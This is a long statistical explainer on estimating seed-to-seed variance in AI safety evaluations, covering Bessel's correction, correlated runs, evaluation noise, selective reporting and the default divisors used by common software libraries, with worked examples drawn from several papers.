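| 5 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2.30 | 3.32 |

When runs are positively correlated, the usual standard error is too small, and adding runs widens the gap. It shrinks towards zero, but the true standard error can't fall below σ√ρ, because averaging doesn't remove variation that every run shares. With a standard deviation σ of 5 points and a correlation ρ of 0.5, that floor is about 3.5 points.

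### Fine-tuning from one pretrained model

Most safety teams start every run from the same downloaded model. Whether this makes their runs correlated depends on the procedure they want to describe.

If the procedure is "fine-tune this particular model", the starting weights are a fixed part of it, like the dataset. The runs can then be independent, and s² is unbiased for the variance between fine-tunes of that model. If the procedure is "pretrain a model and then fine-tune it", the fine-tunes all share a single pretraining run. Any weakness that run happened to leave in the model affects every score, so the scores are correlated.

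Data from Chang and colleagues give an idea of the size of this correlation. Pretraining accounted for 32 of the 51 percentage points of variance within a data recipe, so the scores of two models from the same pretraining run would have a correlation of 32/51, or 0.63. If a team trained three models from one pretraining run and used them to estimate the recipe's average, the usual standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.5.

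More fine-tunes of the same pretrained model would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.63 the error of the mean can't fall below 0.79σ, however many the team runs. Two models from separate pretraining runs bring it down to 0.71σ. The variance shares are uncertain, but two pretraining runs give a smaller error than any number of fine-tunes of one model whenever pretraining accounts for more than half of the variance within a recipe.

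A team that does have several pretrained models can avoid the problem by averaging within each one first. The numbers here are invented.

| Pretrained model | Scores of its fine-tunes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9%, 15% | 12% |
| B | 12%, 18% | 15% |
| C | 17%, 21%, 25% | 21% |

The three means don't share a pretraining run, so they can be uncorrelated. Their variances are unequal because C's mean is taken over three fine-tunes and the others over two, but Vardeman and Wendelberger's result allows for that. The standard deviation of the means is 4.58 points and the standard error is 4.58/√3 = 2.65 points. Treating the seven scores as independent runs would give a standard error of 2.03 points, which is too small.

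Vardeman and Wendelberger also use their result to separate the two sources of variance. The squared deviations of the seven scores from their own group means sum to 68, with four degrees of freedom, so the fine-tuning variance is about 17. Fine-tuning adds about 7.6 to the variance of the group means, which is 17 times the average of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. The group means have a variance of 21, which leaves 13.4 for pretraining. The standard deviations are 4.1 points for fine-tuning and 3.7 for pretraining. The pretraining figure is very rough because there are only three pretrained models.

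### Shared components, data orders and saved copies

Runs can share parts other than their starting weights. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that monitors a language model's internal activations while it writes a response. The safeguard has a codebook of 800 vectors, each representing a recurring pattern of activations. A small neural network, the detector, reads the activations and the matching codebook entries and estimates whether the response is harmful.

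Garg and colleagues trained the detectors with seeds 42, 43 and 44 for three language models and two datasets, and they report the mean and sample standard deviation for each combination. But they trained the codebook only with seed 42 and reused it, along with the detector settings they had chosen, for the other two seeds. They state that their figures measure how much the detector varies with a fixed codebook and don't cover the full pipeline.

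Even this partial spread is large enough to change which detector scores higher. The main results compare TRACE with an earlier detector called Kelp by F1, a score that combines the share of harmful responses a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On complete responses from the model InternLM3-8B in the WildGuard dataset, TRACE scored 0.720 with seed 42 and Kelp scored 0.749. The three-seed mean for TRACE is 0.743 and the standard deviation is 0.023, which implies that the other two seeds scored about 0.742 and 0.766. With the higher-scoring of those two seeds, TRACE would have beaten Kelp.

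The fixed codebook probably hides more variance in some parts of TRACE than in others. For Qwen3-8B, removing the codebook features from the detector changed F1 by at most 0.007, so retraining the codebook might add little to the spread in detection. TRACE's steering component changes activations to make responses less harmful. It uses the codebook to determine which activations to change and in what direction, so steering could depend much more on the codebook's seed. Garg and colleagues repeated only the detectors with new seeds, so their experiments can't show whether it does.

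A team may accidentally give every run the same data order if its training script uses the seed to set the initial weights but shuffles the data with a default seed. If that order happens to put many harmful examples near the end, all the scores may rise together. The resulting s² estimates only the variance due to the initial weights. That is the right figure if everyone who uses the procedure will keep the same order, but if they will reshuffle the data, the team should reshuffle it for each run too.

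Copies of one model saved at different points in its training are a more obvious case. They share their initial weights, their data order and most of their training, so their scores can be very close. If the correlation between their scores is 0.9, the standard error computed from three copies from a single run is too small by a factor of 5.3.

With five seeds and five saved epochs, Fraser and colleagues had 25 models for each combination of base model and dataset. They compared the five seeds at each epoch instead of treating the 25 models as 25 runs. If scores within each run had a correlation of 0.9, the 25 scores would determine the overall average about as precisely as 5.4 independent ones. This is 25 divided by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scores in each correlated group and ρ is the correlation within it.

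### Forty-five runs worth twelve

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) first treated the runs in their experiment as independent, then found that they were correlated. They studied AI agents that answer questions using a store of notes and add each answer to the store. Some of the initial notes were false, and the score was the share of false notes at the end. The experiment involved no training. Each seed selected a topic and the false value in the notes, and five different models then answered questions on that topic.

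Each condition had 45 runs, one for each combination of nine seeds and five models. In the condition analysed, the seed accounted for 68.8% of the variance. On four of the nine seed topics, all five models ended with heavily contaminated notes, and on the other five, all of them ended with mostly clean ones. The correlation between runs with the same seed was 0.69, which gives a design effect of about 3.75, so the 45 runs carried as much information about the average as about 12 independent runs. Treating the runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.056. Allowing for the shared seeds raised it by a factor of 1.86, to 0.105.

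In data from only the first three seeds, the seed appeared to account for 2.0% of the variance, so a team with three seeds could check its data for this problem and wrongly conclude that it was absent. Chen and colleagues later ran 44 seeds and found design effects of 3.56 to 3.66 for averages of this kind. They conclude that they should have spent their budget on more seeds and fewer models.

The same correlation is useful when a team compares two treatments. Chen and colleagues tested different schedules for adding verified notes to the store, using the same seeds for each. A difficult topic raised the share of false notes under both schedules, so subtracting one score from the other removed much of its effect. For these differences, treating the runs as independent made the standard error slightly too large, at 0.037 instead of 0.034.

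A safety team comparing two fine-tuning datasets can run the comparison in pairs. Both runs in a pair start from the same pretrained model with the same seed, and the team calculates the difference in their harmful-response rates. If the two scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it compared with unpaired runs. The team then estimates this variance from the differences, using n − 1 as the divisor, where n is the number of pairs. The pairs must still be uncorrelated with each other, and a shared effect cancels fully only if it moves both scores by the same amount.

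### Overlapping training and test data

Some researchers use the seed to split a fixed dataset into training and test sets. Each seed gives a different split of the same examples, so the scores are correlated as estimates of how a method would perform on new data. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, objected that most significance tests in the machine-learning literature ignored the variability due to the choice of training set. Fuchs and Kreiss (2026), in *Beyond Differences*, use the correction from the 2003 journal version of Nadeau and Bengio's paper.

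Fuchs and Kreiss compare methods for estimating by what factor a treatment, such as a marketing email, changes a person's chance of a certain outcome, such as making a purchase. For each real dataset they used 30 seeds, and each seed set aside a random 20% of the data for testing. They calculated the difference between two methods for every seed and then the average difference. The usual variance of that average would be s²/J, where J is the number of seeds. The corrected variance is

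s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

This formula follows from the two results for equally correlated runs. Since s² averages σ²(1 − ρ), dividing it by 1 − ρ gives an unbiased estimate of σ². Substituting that estimate for σ² in σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J and simplifying gives the corrected variance.

ρ cannot be estimated from the 30 differences, so its value has to come from elsewhere. The classic choice sets ρ/(1 − ρ) equal to the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. With 20% of the data for testing and 80% for training, this ratio is 0.25, so ρ is 0.2. For 30 seeds, the multiplier of s² rises from 0.033 to 0.283, which makes the standard error 2.9 times as large. Even with unlimited seeds, the standard error would not fall below half of s.

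Fuchs and Kreiss use the classic value of ρ for datasets where they trained on everything outside the test set. For larger datasets, they estimate ρ as a weighted average of the overlap between test sets and the overlap between training sets. The weights are the share of variance due to the test sample and the share due to everything else. On Criteo, an advertising dataset with 14 million records, the overlaps were 3.6% for the test sets and 2.4% for the relevant training examples, so ρ must lie between 0.024 and 0.036, and the standard error grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. For their simulated data, they drew a fresh sample for every seed, so ρ was zero and they used an ordinary paired t-test.

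They conclude that the size of the test sample, not the number of seeds, limits which differences they can detect in their real datasets. Running thirty more seeds would have used more computing time and added little information.

The detectors in TRACE also share data. Each was trained on about 90% of the same pool of responses, with the seed determining which ones, so any two detectors shared roughly nine-tenths of their training examples. All were tested on one fixed test set. The spread in their scores therefore measures how much results vary with retraining on that pool. A team that collected new responses for each detector could see a larger spread.

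### Changing the procedure between runs

The other condition is that the runs have the same true mean. If their true means differ, the expected value of s² is the average of the runs' variances plus the variance of their true means, calculated with n − 1 as the divisor. The second term is then positive, so unequal means inflate s² on average.

A team might fix a fault in its data after the first run and lengthen the training after the second. Suppose these changes move the true mean harmful-response rate from 12% to 16% and then to 20%. The true means have a variance of (16 + 0 + 16)/2 = 16. If the true standard deviation around each mean is 5 points, s² averages 25 + 16 = 41, or a spread of about 6.4 points. No single version of the procedure has that spread, even though the larger number may look like a cautious estimate. If the runs are also positively correlated, the correlation lowers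 s², so the two errors can offset each other and go unnoticed.

If the team draws each run's learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) at random from the same fixed range, all the runs have the same true mean, which is the average score over that range. Their s² is then an unbiased estimate of the variance in scores under a broader procedure that includes the choice of learning rate. Readers can use s² correctly only if the team reports which settings varied.

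### Choosing which runs to keep

The argument assumes that the team reports its runs regardless of their scores. If it trains three models, drops the one with the worst safety score and reports the other two, Bessel's correction no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. With independent normal scores, the corrected variance averages 59% of σ², and s averages about 0.60σ, compared with 0.80σ for two unselected runs. The mean harmful-response rate is also too low, by 0.42σ on average.

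In the invented example, dropping the run at 21% leaves 12% and 15%, so the team would report a mean of 13.5% and an s of 2.12 points instead of 16% and 4.58 points. Dropping whichever run lies farthest from the other two understates the spread more, on average, than dropping the highest run, even though it may seem more neutral. The two closest of three normal scores have an average s of 0.32σ.

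A team can also bias its variance estimate by letting the scores determine when it stops training models. In the two-outcome example, where runs score 10% or 30% and the true variance is 100, a team might train two models, stop if their scores agree and train a third only if they differ. Half the time, the team stops at two and s² is zero. The other half, it ends up with two equal scores and one different score, and s² is 133. The average s² is 67, a third below the true variance, even though the team reports every run.

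Some exclusions are harmless. If a power cut stops a run, the team can replace it, because the cause is unrelated to the run's safety score. A team may also discard runs whose training visibly fails, provided it sets the rule in advance and describes it. In that case, s² applies to the models produced by the procedure "train, and start again if training fails". The rule must not depend on the safety score, unless anyone who uses the procedure would apply the same test before keeping a model.

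A team can use consecutive seeds such as 42, 43 and 44 if it fixes them beforehand. A good random number generator produces unrelated sequences from neighbouring seeds, so these work as well as three seeds picked at random. If the team instead tried seeds 40 to 49 and reported the three best, it would be selecting runs by their results.

A seed already used for tuning deserves more suspicion. Garg and colleagues chose their detector settings with seed 42 and then counted it among their three seeds, so its detectors might have had an advantage and therefore a different true mean. Their results show no clear sign of this, since seed 42 was above the three-seed mean on seven of the twelve reported F1 scores and below it on five.

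## Separating training variability from evaluation noise

The calculations so far treated the scores of 12%, 15% and 21% as exact. But if the team tested the 12% model again with new answers, it might score 10% or 14%. The spread across runs therefore includes *evaluation noise* as well as differences from training, and Bessel's correction does not separate the two.

### A model with two levels

Each score can be written as

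score = μ + a + e

Here μ is the procedure's true mean and a is the distance from μ to the rate this particular model would settle at if the team kept testing it. The last term, e, is the error of one finite test. Let τ² be the variance of a, and v the average variance of e. For any given model the test errors average zero, so they are uncorrelated with a and the variances add:

variance of a score = τ² + v

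This sum is the σ² of the earlier sections. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) splits the variance of a benchmark score in the same way, into "training instability" and "expected evaluation noise".

If the runs are uncorrelated, s² averages τ² + v. Dividing by n − 1 makes s² an unbiased estimator of the sum, which is larger than τ² whenever there is any noise. Miratrix, in *Inflated Variance Derivation*, works through the same problem with schools. The variance of the schools' average maths scores overstates how much the schools differ, because each average comes from a limited number of pupils. The remedy is to estimate the noise separately and subtract it:

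estimate of τ² = s² − average estimated noise variance

### Subtracting the noise from three runs

Suppose each invented score comes from 200 independent responses. The noise variance of a score of p percent is then p(100 − p)/200. This is the *binomial* formula, which also gives the variance of the proportion of heads in coin flips.

| Run | Harmful responses | Score | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
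| 1 | 24 of 200 | 12% | 5.28 |
| 2 | 30 of 200 | 15% | 6.38 |
| 3 | 42 of 200 | 21% | 8.30 |
| **Average** | **32 of 200** | **16%** | **6.65** |

The team subtracts 6.65 from the variance across runs, and the choice of divisor now matters more.

| Divisor | Variance across runs | After subtraction | Training standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | 21 | 14.35 | 3.8 points |
| n | 14 | 7.35 | 2.7 points |

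Before subtracting the noise variance of 6.65, the standard deviation computed with n was 18% lower than the one computed with n − 1. After subtraction it is 28% lower, because 6.65 is a larger share of the smaller variance. The bias grows too. If τ² is 14.35 and v is 6.65, dividing by n with three runs gives an average estimate of 7.35, about half the true training variance. If noise makes up two-thirds of the total variance, the average estimate is zero, however large τ² is.

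The noise figure itself needs a small Bessel's correction, because each run's variance is calculated from that run's own observed rate. Dividing by 199 instead of 200 raises the average from 6.65 to 6.68, which makes no practical difference here.

Even with the right divisor, 3.8 points is a rough estimate. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of s² with three runs equals σ², so the estimated training variance is about 14 with a standard error of about 21. Longer tests would reduce v but leave most of this uncertainty, because it comes from having only three models.

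### Negative estimates

Estimating τ² by subtraction can give a negative number, even though τ² itself is never negative. If all three models had the same underlying rate, s² would average 6.65 and would fall below that about 63% of the time, making the estimate negative. Even if τ² is 14.35, about 27% of teams with three runs will get a negative estimate, or 38% if they divide by n instead of n − 1. Replacing every negative estimate with zero makes the estimator too high on average, so a reviewer who wants to average the results of many studies should keep the negative values.

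This happens in real scores reported by Chang and colleagues. For one of their data recipes, they ran the later training on each of three pretrained models with four seeds. Each score is the percentage of jailbreak responses that their automatic judge did not label as refusals.

| Pretrained model | Scores with four later seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9, 47.5, 51.2, 46.9 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 48.2, 50.6, 49.7, 46.8 | 48.8 |
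| 3 | 46.3, 49.5, 51.0, 50.8 | 49.4 |

The corrected variance within rows averages 3.74, so the later seeds alone should give the row means a variance of 3.74/4 = 0.94. The row means have a variance of 0.26, which makes the estimated variance due to pretraining 0.26 − 0.94 = −0.67. The estimate can be negative even when pretraining affects the score. Across all 25 recipes, pretraining accounted on average for more variance than the later seed, and with those average shares, a design of this size would still give a negative estimate about 12% of the time.

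Evaluation noise hardly matters in these data. Each model gave about 64,000 responses, so the noise variance is at most 0.04, about 1% of the observed variance of 3.74. Subtracting the noise variance matters for tests with a few hundred responses.

A negative estimate can also mean that the noise formula is wrong. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) measures how much scores vary across eight pretraining seeds of a model with 410 million parameters, scaled so that pure binomial sampling would give 0.32. HellaSwag came out at 0.62, but three other multiple-choice benchmarks came out at about 0.20, well below that supposed minimum. On those three, the models gave nearly the same answers whatever the seed, so subtracting binomial noise would have removed more variation than the scores had.

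### Why the binomial formula is unsafe

The binomial formula treats the 200 responses as independent, as if each answered a new prompt drawn at random. Safety tests usually give every run the same prompts and often collect several responses to each. A model may comply with one prompt nearly every time and with another almost never, so five responses to one prompt carry less information about the model's overall compliance rate than one response to each of five prompts.

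In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) splits the variance of scores into *data noise*, which comes from prompts differing in difficulty, and *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same prompt. For scores of 0 or 1, the two add up to the binomial variance p(1 − p). If the team repeats the test with the same prompts, only prediction noise changes the score.

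Suppose the team used 40 prompts with five responses to each, and that responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Data noise and prediction noise then each make up half of the binomial variance.

| Test given to each run | Noise variance | Training standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, new for each run | 6.65 | 3.8 points |
| 40 prompts, new for each run, five responses each | 19.95 | 1.0 point |
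| The same 40 prompts for all runs, five responses each | 3.33 | 4.2 points |

In the second row, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, which triples the noise and leaves almost no variation to attribute to training. In the third row, the runs share their prompts, so only the prediction half counts as noise. The 4.2 points then measure how much the models differ on those 40 prompts. If the models also answer deterministically, there is no prediction noise to subtract.

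Wang shows that a team can estimate prediction noise more precisely by averaging the variances within questions than by taking the variance of one model's scores over several runs of the whole test. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the variance of the within-question estimate was about 500 times smaller. Averaging within questions works because a model's random errors on different questions are independent. It does not work for training seeds, since a new seed changes the answers to all the questions together.

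With so few answers per question, dividing by n − 1 matters again. Wang compared pairs of models on 500 maths problems and estimated how much the difference between them varied from problem to problem. With five answers per problem and no correction for that small number, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems, because averaging does not remove bias. Wang leaves out the correction for the number of problems because there are enough of them that it would not matter.

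### What shared prompts hide

The standard deviation across runs scored on the same prompts does not measure how much the scores would change on new prompts, because the prompts' average difficulty cancels when the mean is subtracted from each score. If a harder set of prompts moved the three scores to 32%, 35% and 41%, the residuals would still be −4, −1 and +5 percentage points.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* distinguishes the sampling error due to the choice of benchmark items from the variation between training runs. Its benchmark of 1,000 items implies a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. The variation between runs, measured with the items fixed, was roughly twice as large. A claim about how the training procedure performs on new items has to account for both.

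A judge's consistent mistakes can cancel in the same way. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the main judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, and an audit against human labels lowered it to 27.8%. This error would not affect the spread if it moved every score equally, but judges do not err equally on every model. The pretraining run accounted for about a third of the variance between models under the main judge and 49% under a second one, while the data recipe's share fell from about half to 23%. Collecting more responses would not settle which judge is right. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how results change with the scoring method, because averaging within one design cannot remove that uncertainty.

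Testing every run on the same prompts removes only part of the evaluation noise. One run may comply with a prompt that another refuses, and these differences stay in the residuals. On a short test, they can make one run look safer than another even if both would have the same rate on a much longer test.

### Jordan's 60,000 runs

The classic measurement of this effect is in Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023). Jordan trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths. The runs at each length differed only in their random seed. After the longest training, 64 epochs, test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

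Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some runs had produced better networks, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so most of the variation came from which images a network happened to get wrong.

To estimate how much the runs really differ, Jordan calculates how often each image's result changes from run to run. If errors on different images are unrelated, the variance of the test score equals the sum of the images' variances divided by m², where m is the number of images. Any excess suggests that some runs are better than others in general. Jordan proves that multiplying this excess by m/(m − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy on all images of that kind. The factor is needed because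 each image's variance includes a small part of the real difference between runs. For the 64-epoch runs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation on the test set.

The method also works with three runs. Suppose the invented models each gave one response to each of the same 200 prompts. With the divisor n − 1, a prompt has a variance of 1/3 if the runs disagree on it and zero if they agree. The amount to subtract, in squared percentage points, is the number of prompts on which the runs disagree divided by 12.

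| Prompts on which the runs disagree | Amount to subtract | Standard deviation on prompts in general |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (the fewest possible) | 1.5 | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 5 | 4.0 points |
| 96 (the most possible) | 8 | 3.6 points |

This removes prediction noise too, since random answers also cause disagreements. The team uses the same runs for both variances, so switching the divisor to n lowers both by a third, and the gap between the divisors goes back to 18%. The calculation assumes that the prompts are an independent sample, but many jailbreak prompts reuse a few templates, so a run that is weak against one template will fail on many prompts.

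The CIFAR-10 results don't establish that seed-to-seed differences in safety are mostly evaluation noise. Jordan found large real differences after only four epochs of training, with a real standard deviation of 0.52 points compared with 0.56 observed on the test set. Over 1,000 fine-tunes of each model on a paraphrase recognition task, the smaller version of BERT had an estimated real standard deviation of 0.21 points compared with 0.80 observed, and the larger version had 2.08 compared with 2.24. Real differences also grew when the test images were unlike the training images. Among networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

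Jailbreak tests probably resemble these exceptions more than the standard case, because their prompts are designed to be unlike what safety training covered. Chang and colleagues' data also suggest this. If a model's responses to the 3,212 prompts varied independently, they would add at most 0.8 to the variance of its score, but the variance across the later seeds alone was 3.74. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points, though some of it may come from templates that the prompts share.

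### How large the two parts are

Fraser and colleagues measured both training variability and evaluation noise in fine-tuned language models. To measure evaluation noise, they ran their 440 prompts five times at temperature 0.7 on each base model and on one fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the base models' scores, enough that one lucky or unlucky evaluation could change a researcher's interpretation. When asked for racist insults, one Llama-based model scolded the user on one attempt and supplied the insults on another.

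They also tested their five-seed models at temperature 0 and attribute all the variation there to the training seed, although a little evaluation noise may remain.

The published ranges at temperature 0.7 do not allow an exact subtraction of the noise, but the binomial formula gives an upper bound on it. With one response to each of 440 fixed prompts and rates between 73% and 82%, the noise variance is at most about 4.5 squared percentage points. In the most extreme case, s lies between 3.2 and 4.9 points, so the training standard deviation is between 2.4 and 4.9 points. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the spread in that case.

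The training seed's share of the variance can differ greatly between conditions of one experiment, so an estimate from one condition may be badly wrong for another. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data with 1.21% unsafe images and on data with none, using five training seeds for each dataset, and measured every model's rate of unsafe images with five generation seeds. With unsafe images in the training data, the 25 rates had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, and the training seed accounted for 6% of the variance. Without them, the standard deviation was 2.68 points and the training seed accounted for 55%, mostly because two of the five models had lower rates.

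The 95% interval for the second condition, 16.7% to 18.8%, has the width expected from 25 independent rates, but the rates came from only five models. Treating each model as one observation widens the interval to roughly 15% to 20.5%. That is still below the first condition's interval, which starts at 21.5%, so the main result holds.

In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of an image-quality score across 25 training seeds, retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model. Generating ten times as many images per model would shrink the variation from image generation by a factor of √10 but leave the variation from retraining unchanged. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), by contrast, evaluation noise could account for all the variation between training runs. Three runs varied by 0.3 points, while re-scoring fixed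 language models on small sets of maths problems gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

The variance left after subtracting evaluation noise need not come from the seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes AI agents trained on three separate batches of data with eight seeds per batch. Testing the same agent twice gave identical results, so the evaluation noise was zero. Yet the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the choice of batch and from run-to-run variation that neither seed nor batch explained.

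### When no run shows a failure

When a harm is rare, all three runs may produce no harmful responses, which makes the result look perfectly repeatable. The scores are all 0%, so the standard deviation is zero with either divisor. The binomial formula also gives zero noise, so subtracting it changes nothing.

Suppose the three models actually fail on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6% of harmful requests. If each gives 200 independent responses, there is a 16% chance that the team will see no failures. Yet over a million such requests, the first model would comply about 1,000 times and the third about 6,000 times. Seeing no failures is evidence that the average rate is not above 0.5%, because if it were, 600 independent responses would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. But the result provides almost no information about how the models differ below that level.

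A single failure is weak evidence that the models differ. If one of three runs has one harmful response out of 200 and the other two have none, the scores are 0%, 0% and 0.5%, and s² is 0.0833. The average noise variance, with 199 as the divisor within each run, is also 0.0833, so the estimated training variance is exactly zero. It would be negative if s² were calculated with a divisor of 3 instead of 2. A fourth run with another 200 responses would probably also score 0%. To learn whether the models differ, the team needs many more responses from each of them, or prompts on which they fail more often.

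## Which divisor software and papers use

Most teams calculate standard deviations with a software library. Unless they specify a divisor, they get the default, which differs between libraries.

### Defaults in common libraries

NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, divides by n. The pandas library, which handles tables of data, divides by n − 1, as does *torch.std*, the standard deviation function in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. Python's built-in statistics module has a separate function for each divisor.

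| Library | Function | Default divisor | Result for 12, 15 and 21 | How to get the other divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | numpy.std | n | 3.74 | ddof=1 |
| pandas | DataFrame.std | n − 1 | 4.58 | ddof=0 |
| PyTorch | torch.std | n − 1 | 4.58 | correction=0 |
| Python | statistics.stdev | n − 1 | 4.58 | use statistics.pstdev |

The setting "ddof", short for "delta degrees of freedom", is the number that the library subtracts from n to get the divisor. In PyTorch this setting is named "correction", and before version 2.0 PyTorch had a true-or-false setting named "unbiased" instead. The name "unbiased" is accurate for the variance but not for the standard deviation, which is still biased when the divisor is n − 1, as NumPy's documentation mentions.

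A team can easily mix the two divisors by accident. If it calculates the spread of its three scores in a pandas table, it gets 4.58 points. If someone later copies the scores into a NumPy array to draw a figure, the error bars will be 3.74 points, and neither library labels its result with the divisor.

With only one run, NumPy's default formula gives a standard deviation of 0, which can end up in a results table unnoticed. Python's stdev function raises an error if it receives fewer than two values.

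The default divisor can change between versions of a library. MindSpore, Huawei's library for training neural networks, is moving from n to n − 1 after version 2.9.0. If a script relies on the default, the standard deviation it reports for the same three scores will be 22% larger after the upgrade.

### The NumPy debate of 2014

In April 2014, contributors to NumPy's mailing list discussed a proposal to change the library's default divisor. Molden (2014), in *Standard Deviation (std)*, argued for keeping n. He saw NumPy as a low-level library that should do little on the user's behalf, and noted that many computing tasks do not need Bessel's correction. People who need it can set ddof or multiply the result by √(n/(n − 1)). Molden accepted n − 1 for pandas because users of a data analysis package would expect it to agree with statistical software such as SPSS.

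Molden also doubted that removing bias is a good reason for the correction, since the uncorrected estimator has a smaller total error. Molden compared the choice to target shooting, preferring a tight group of shots slightly off centre to shots scattered evenly around the bullseye. Another contributor, Bago, agreed and added that dividing by n − 1 doesn't give an unbiased standard deviation.

Josef (2014) answered that dividing by n − 1 still leaves less bias than dividing by n. Josef was mainly concerned that with a variance estimate that is too low, t-tests on small samples produce too many significant differences and confidence intervals are too short.

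That effect is moderate. With three independent, normally distributed scores, a 95% t interval calculated from the uncorrected standard deviation contains the true mean 92.8% of the time instead of 95%.

NumPy still divides by n, but its documentation now describes both divisors and includes a warning that many other libraries use n − 1. Molden was largely thinking of programmers who want a basic operation on an array, and Josef of people drawing conclusions from a sample. A safety team with three runs belongs to Josef's group, but that alone does not settle which divisor it should use.

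### Working out an unstated divisor

When a paper lists the score of every run, readers can calculate the standard deviation with each divisor and see which result matches the reported figure. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity and lists scores for four training seeds per version. Versions v2, v4 and v6 started training on different kinds of text, and v7 used a different mix of fine-tuning data.

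| Score | Four runs | With n | With n − 1 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality, v2 | 0.700, 0.800, 0.800, 0.800 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| Chat quality, v4 | 0.500, 0.800, 0.800, 0.700 | 0.122 | 0.141 | 0.122 |
| Chat quality, v6 | 0.600, 0.600, 0.700, 0.800 | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Chat quality, v7 | 0.900, 0.800, 0.600, 0.600 | 0.130 | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| Choice of tool, v7 | 0.280, 0.160, 0.200, 0.280 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.052 |
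| Keyword recall, v7 | 0.336, 0.331, 0.325, 0.336 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The first five rows match n and rule out n − 1. The keyword scores fit either divisor, because both give 0.005 after rounding. With four runs, the two results differ by only 15%, so a standard deviation reported to one significant figure is often not precise enough to show which divisor was used.

If a paper gives only the mean, lowest and highest scores from three runs, readers can still work out the remaining score. With a mean of 16% and extremes of 12% and 21%, it is 3 × 16 − 12 − 21 = 15%. This calculation triples any rounding error in the mean, so the mean needs an extra decimal place.

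Readers who know the divisor and the number of runs can convert the published figure without the individual scores. Multiplying 0.043 by √(4/3) gives 0.050. *Closed forms and open obstructions* (2026), a mathematical study of the variance of three observations, uses the factor √(3/2) in the same way to relate its results to an earlier paper by Rietz, who divided by n.

The divisor affects one of Santillana's claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.631 for chat quality, and Santillana writes that the v2 average of 0.775 is higher by more than three times v2's standard deviation. The difference of 0.144 is 3.3 standard deviations with a divisor of n but 2.9 with n − 1. Neither multiple deserves much weight, because all sixteen chat scores in the table are multiples of 0.1, and if one v2 run had scored 0.1 higher, the standard deviation would be zero with either divisor.

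More importantly, the individual scores also show that none of the four seeds has v2 beating v4 and v4 beating v6 for chat quality, although Santillana reports that order at every seed. With seed 42, for example, v4 scored 0.500 and v6 scored 0.600, and with seed 7, v2 and v4 tied at 0.800. The three averages fall in the order Santillana describes, so a reader who saw only averages and standard deviations could not have found the error.

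None of these scores measures safety. Santillana does report a safety test with 499 adversarial prompts, such as requests for malware. An automatic classifier found signs of risk in 21.0% of one model's answers and 17.0% of those from a fine-tuned version of it. Each rate comes from a single trained model, so a seed-to-seed spread can't be calculated from these results.

### Papers that state the divisor

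A paper can state its divisor in one sentence. In *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026) train every model with three seeds and specify that their standard deviations use n − 1, because the seeds are a sample of the possible training outcomes, not all of them. They add that with three seeds this makes the standard deviation 1.22 times as large as dividing by n would. Their models represent the shapes of inkjet droplets, so this paper does not measure safety either.

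*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of design choices in small language models, gives its full formula for estimating the standard deviation of the models' loss (a measure of prediction error) between runs. The formula combines five runs of one configuration with two runs of each of fifteen others. It adds four times the sample variance of the five runs and, for each pair, half the squared difference between its two runs, which is the corrected variance of two scores. Dividing the sum by 4 + 15 = 19 and taking the square root gives 0.0036.

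This example also shows that the divisor can matter even when the total number of runs is large, here 35. Dividing by 35 instead of 19 would have lowered the standard deviation by 26%, to about 0.0027. Most of the runs come in pairs, and each pair loses one of its two degrees of freedom because its mean is estimated separately.

### What safety papers report

Many safety papers omit more basic details than the divisor. The following studies are only examples, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

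| Study | Training runs per condition | What it reports | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 5 | Band from lowest to highest score | Not needed |
| Garg and colleagues | 3 | Mean and sample standard deviation | n − 1, by the usual meaning of "sample" |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2 | Separate results for each seed | Not needed |
| Domingues and colleagues | 1 | Single result | Not applicable |

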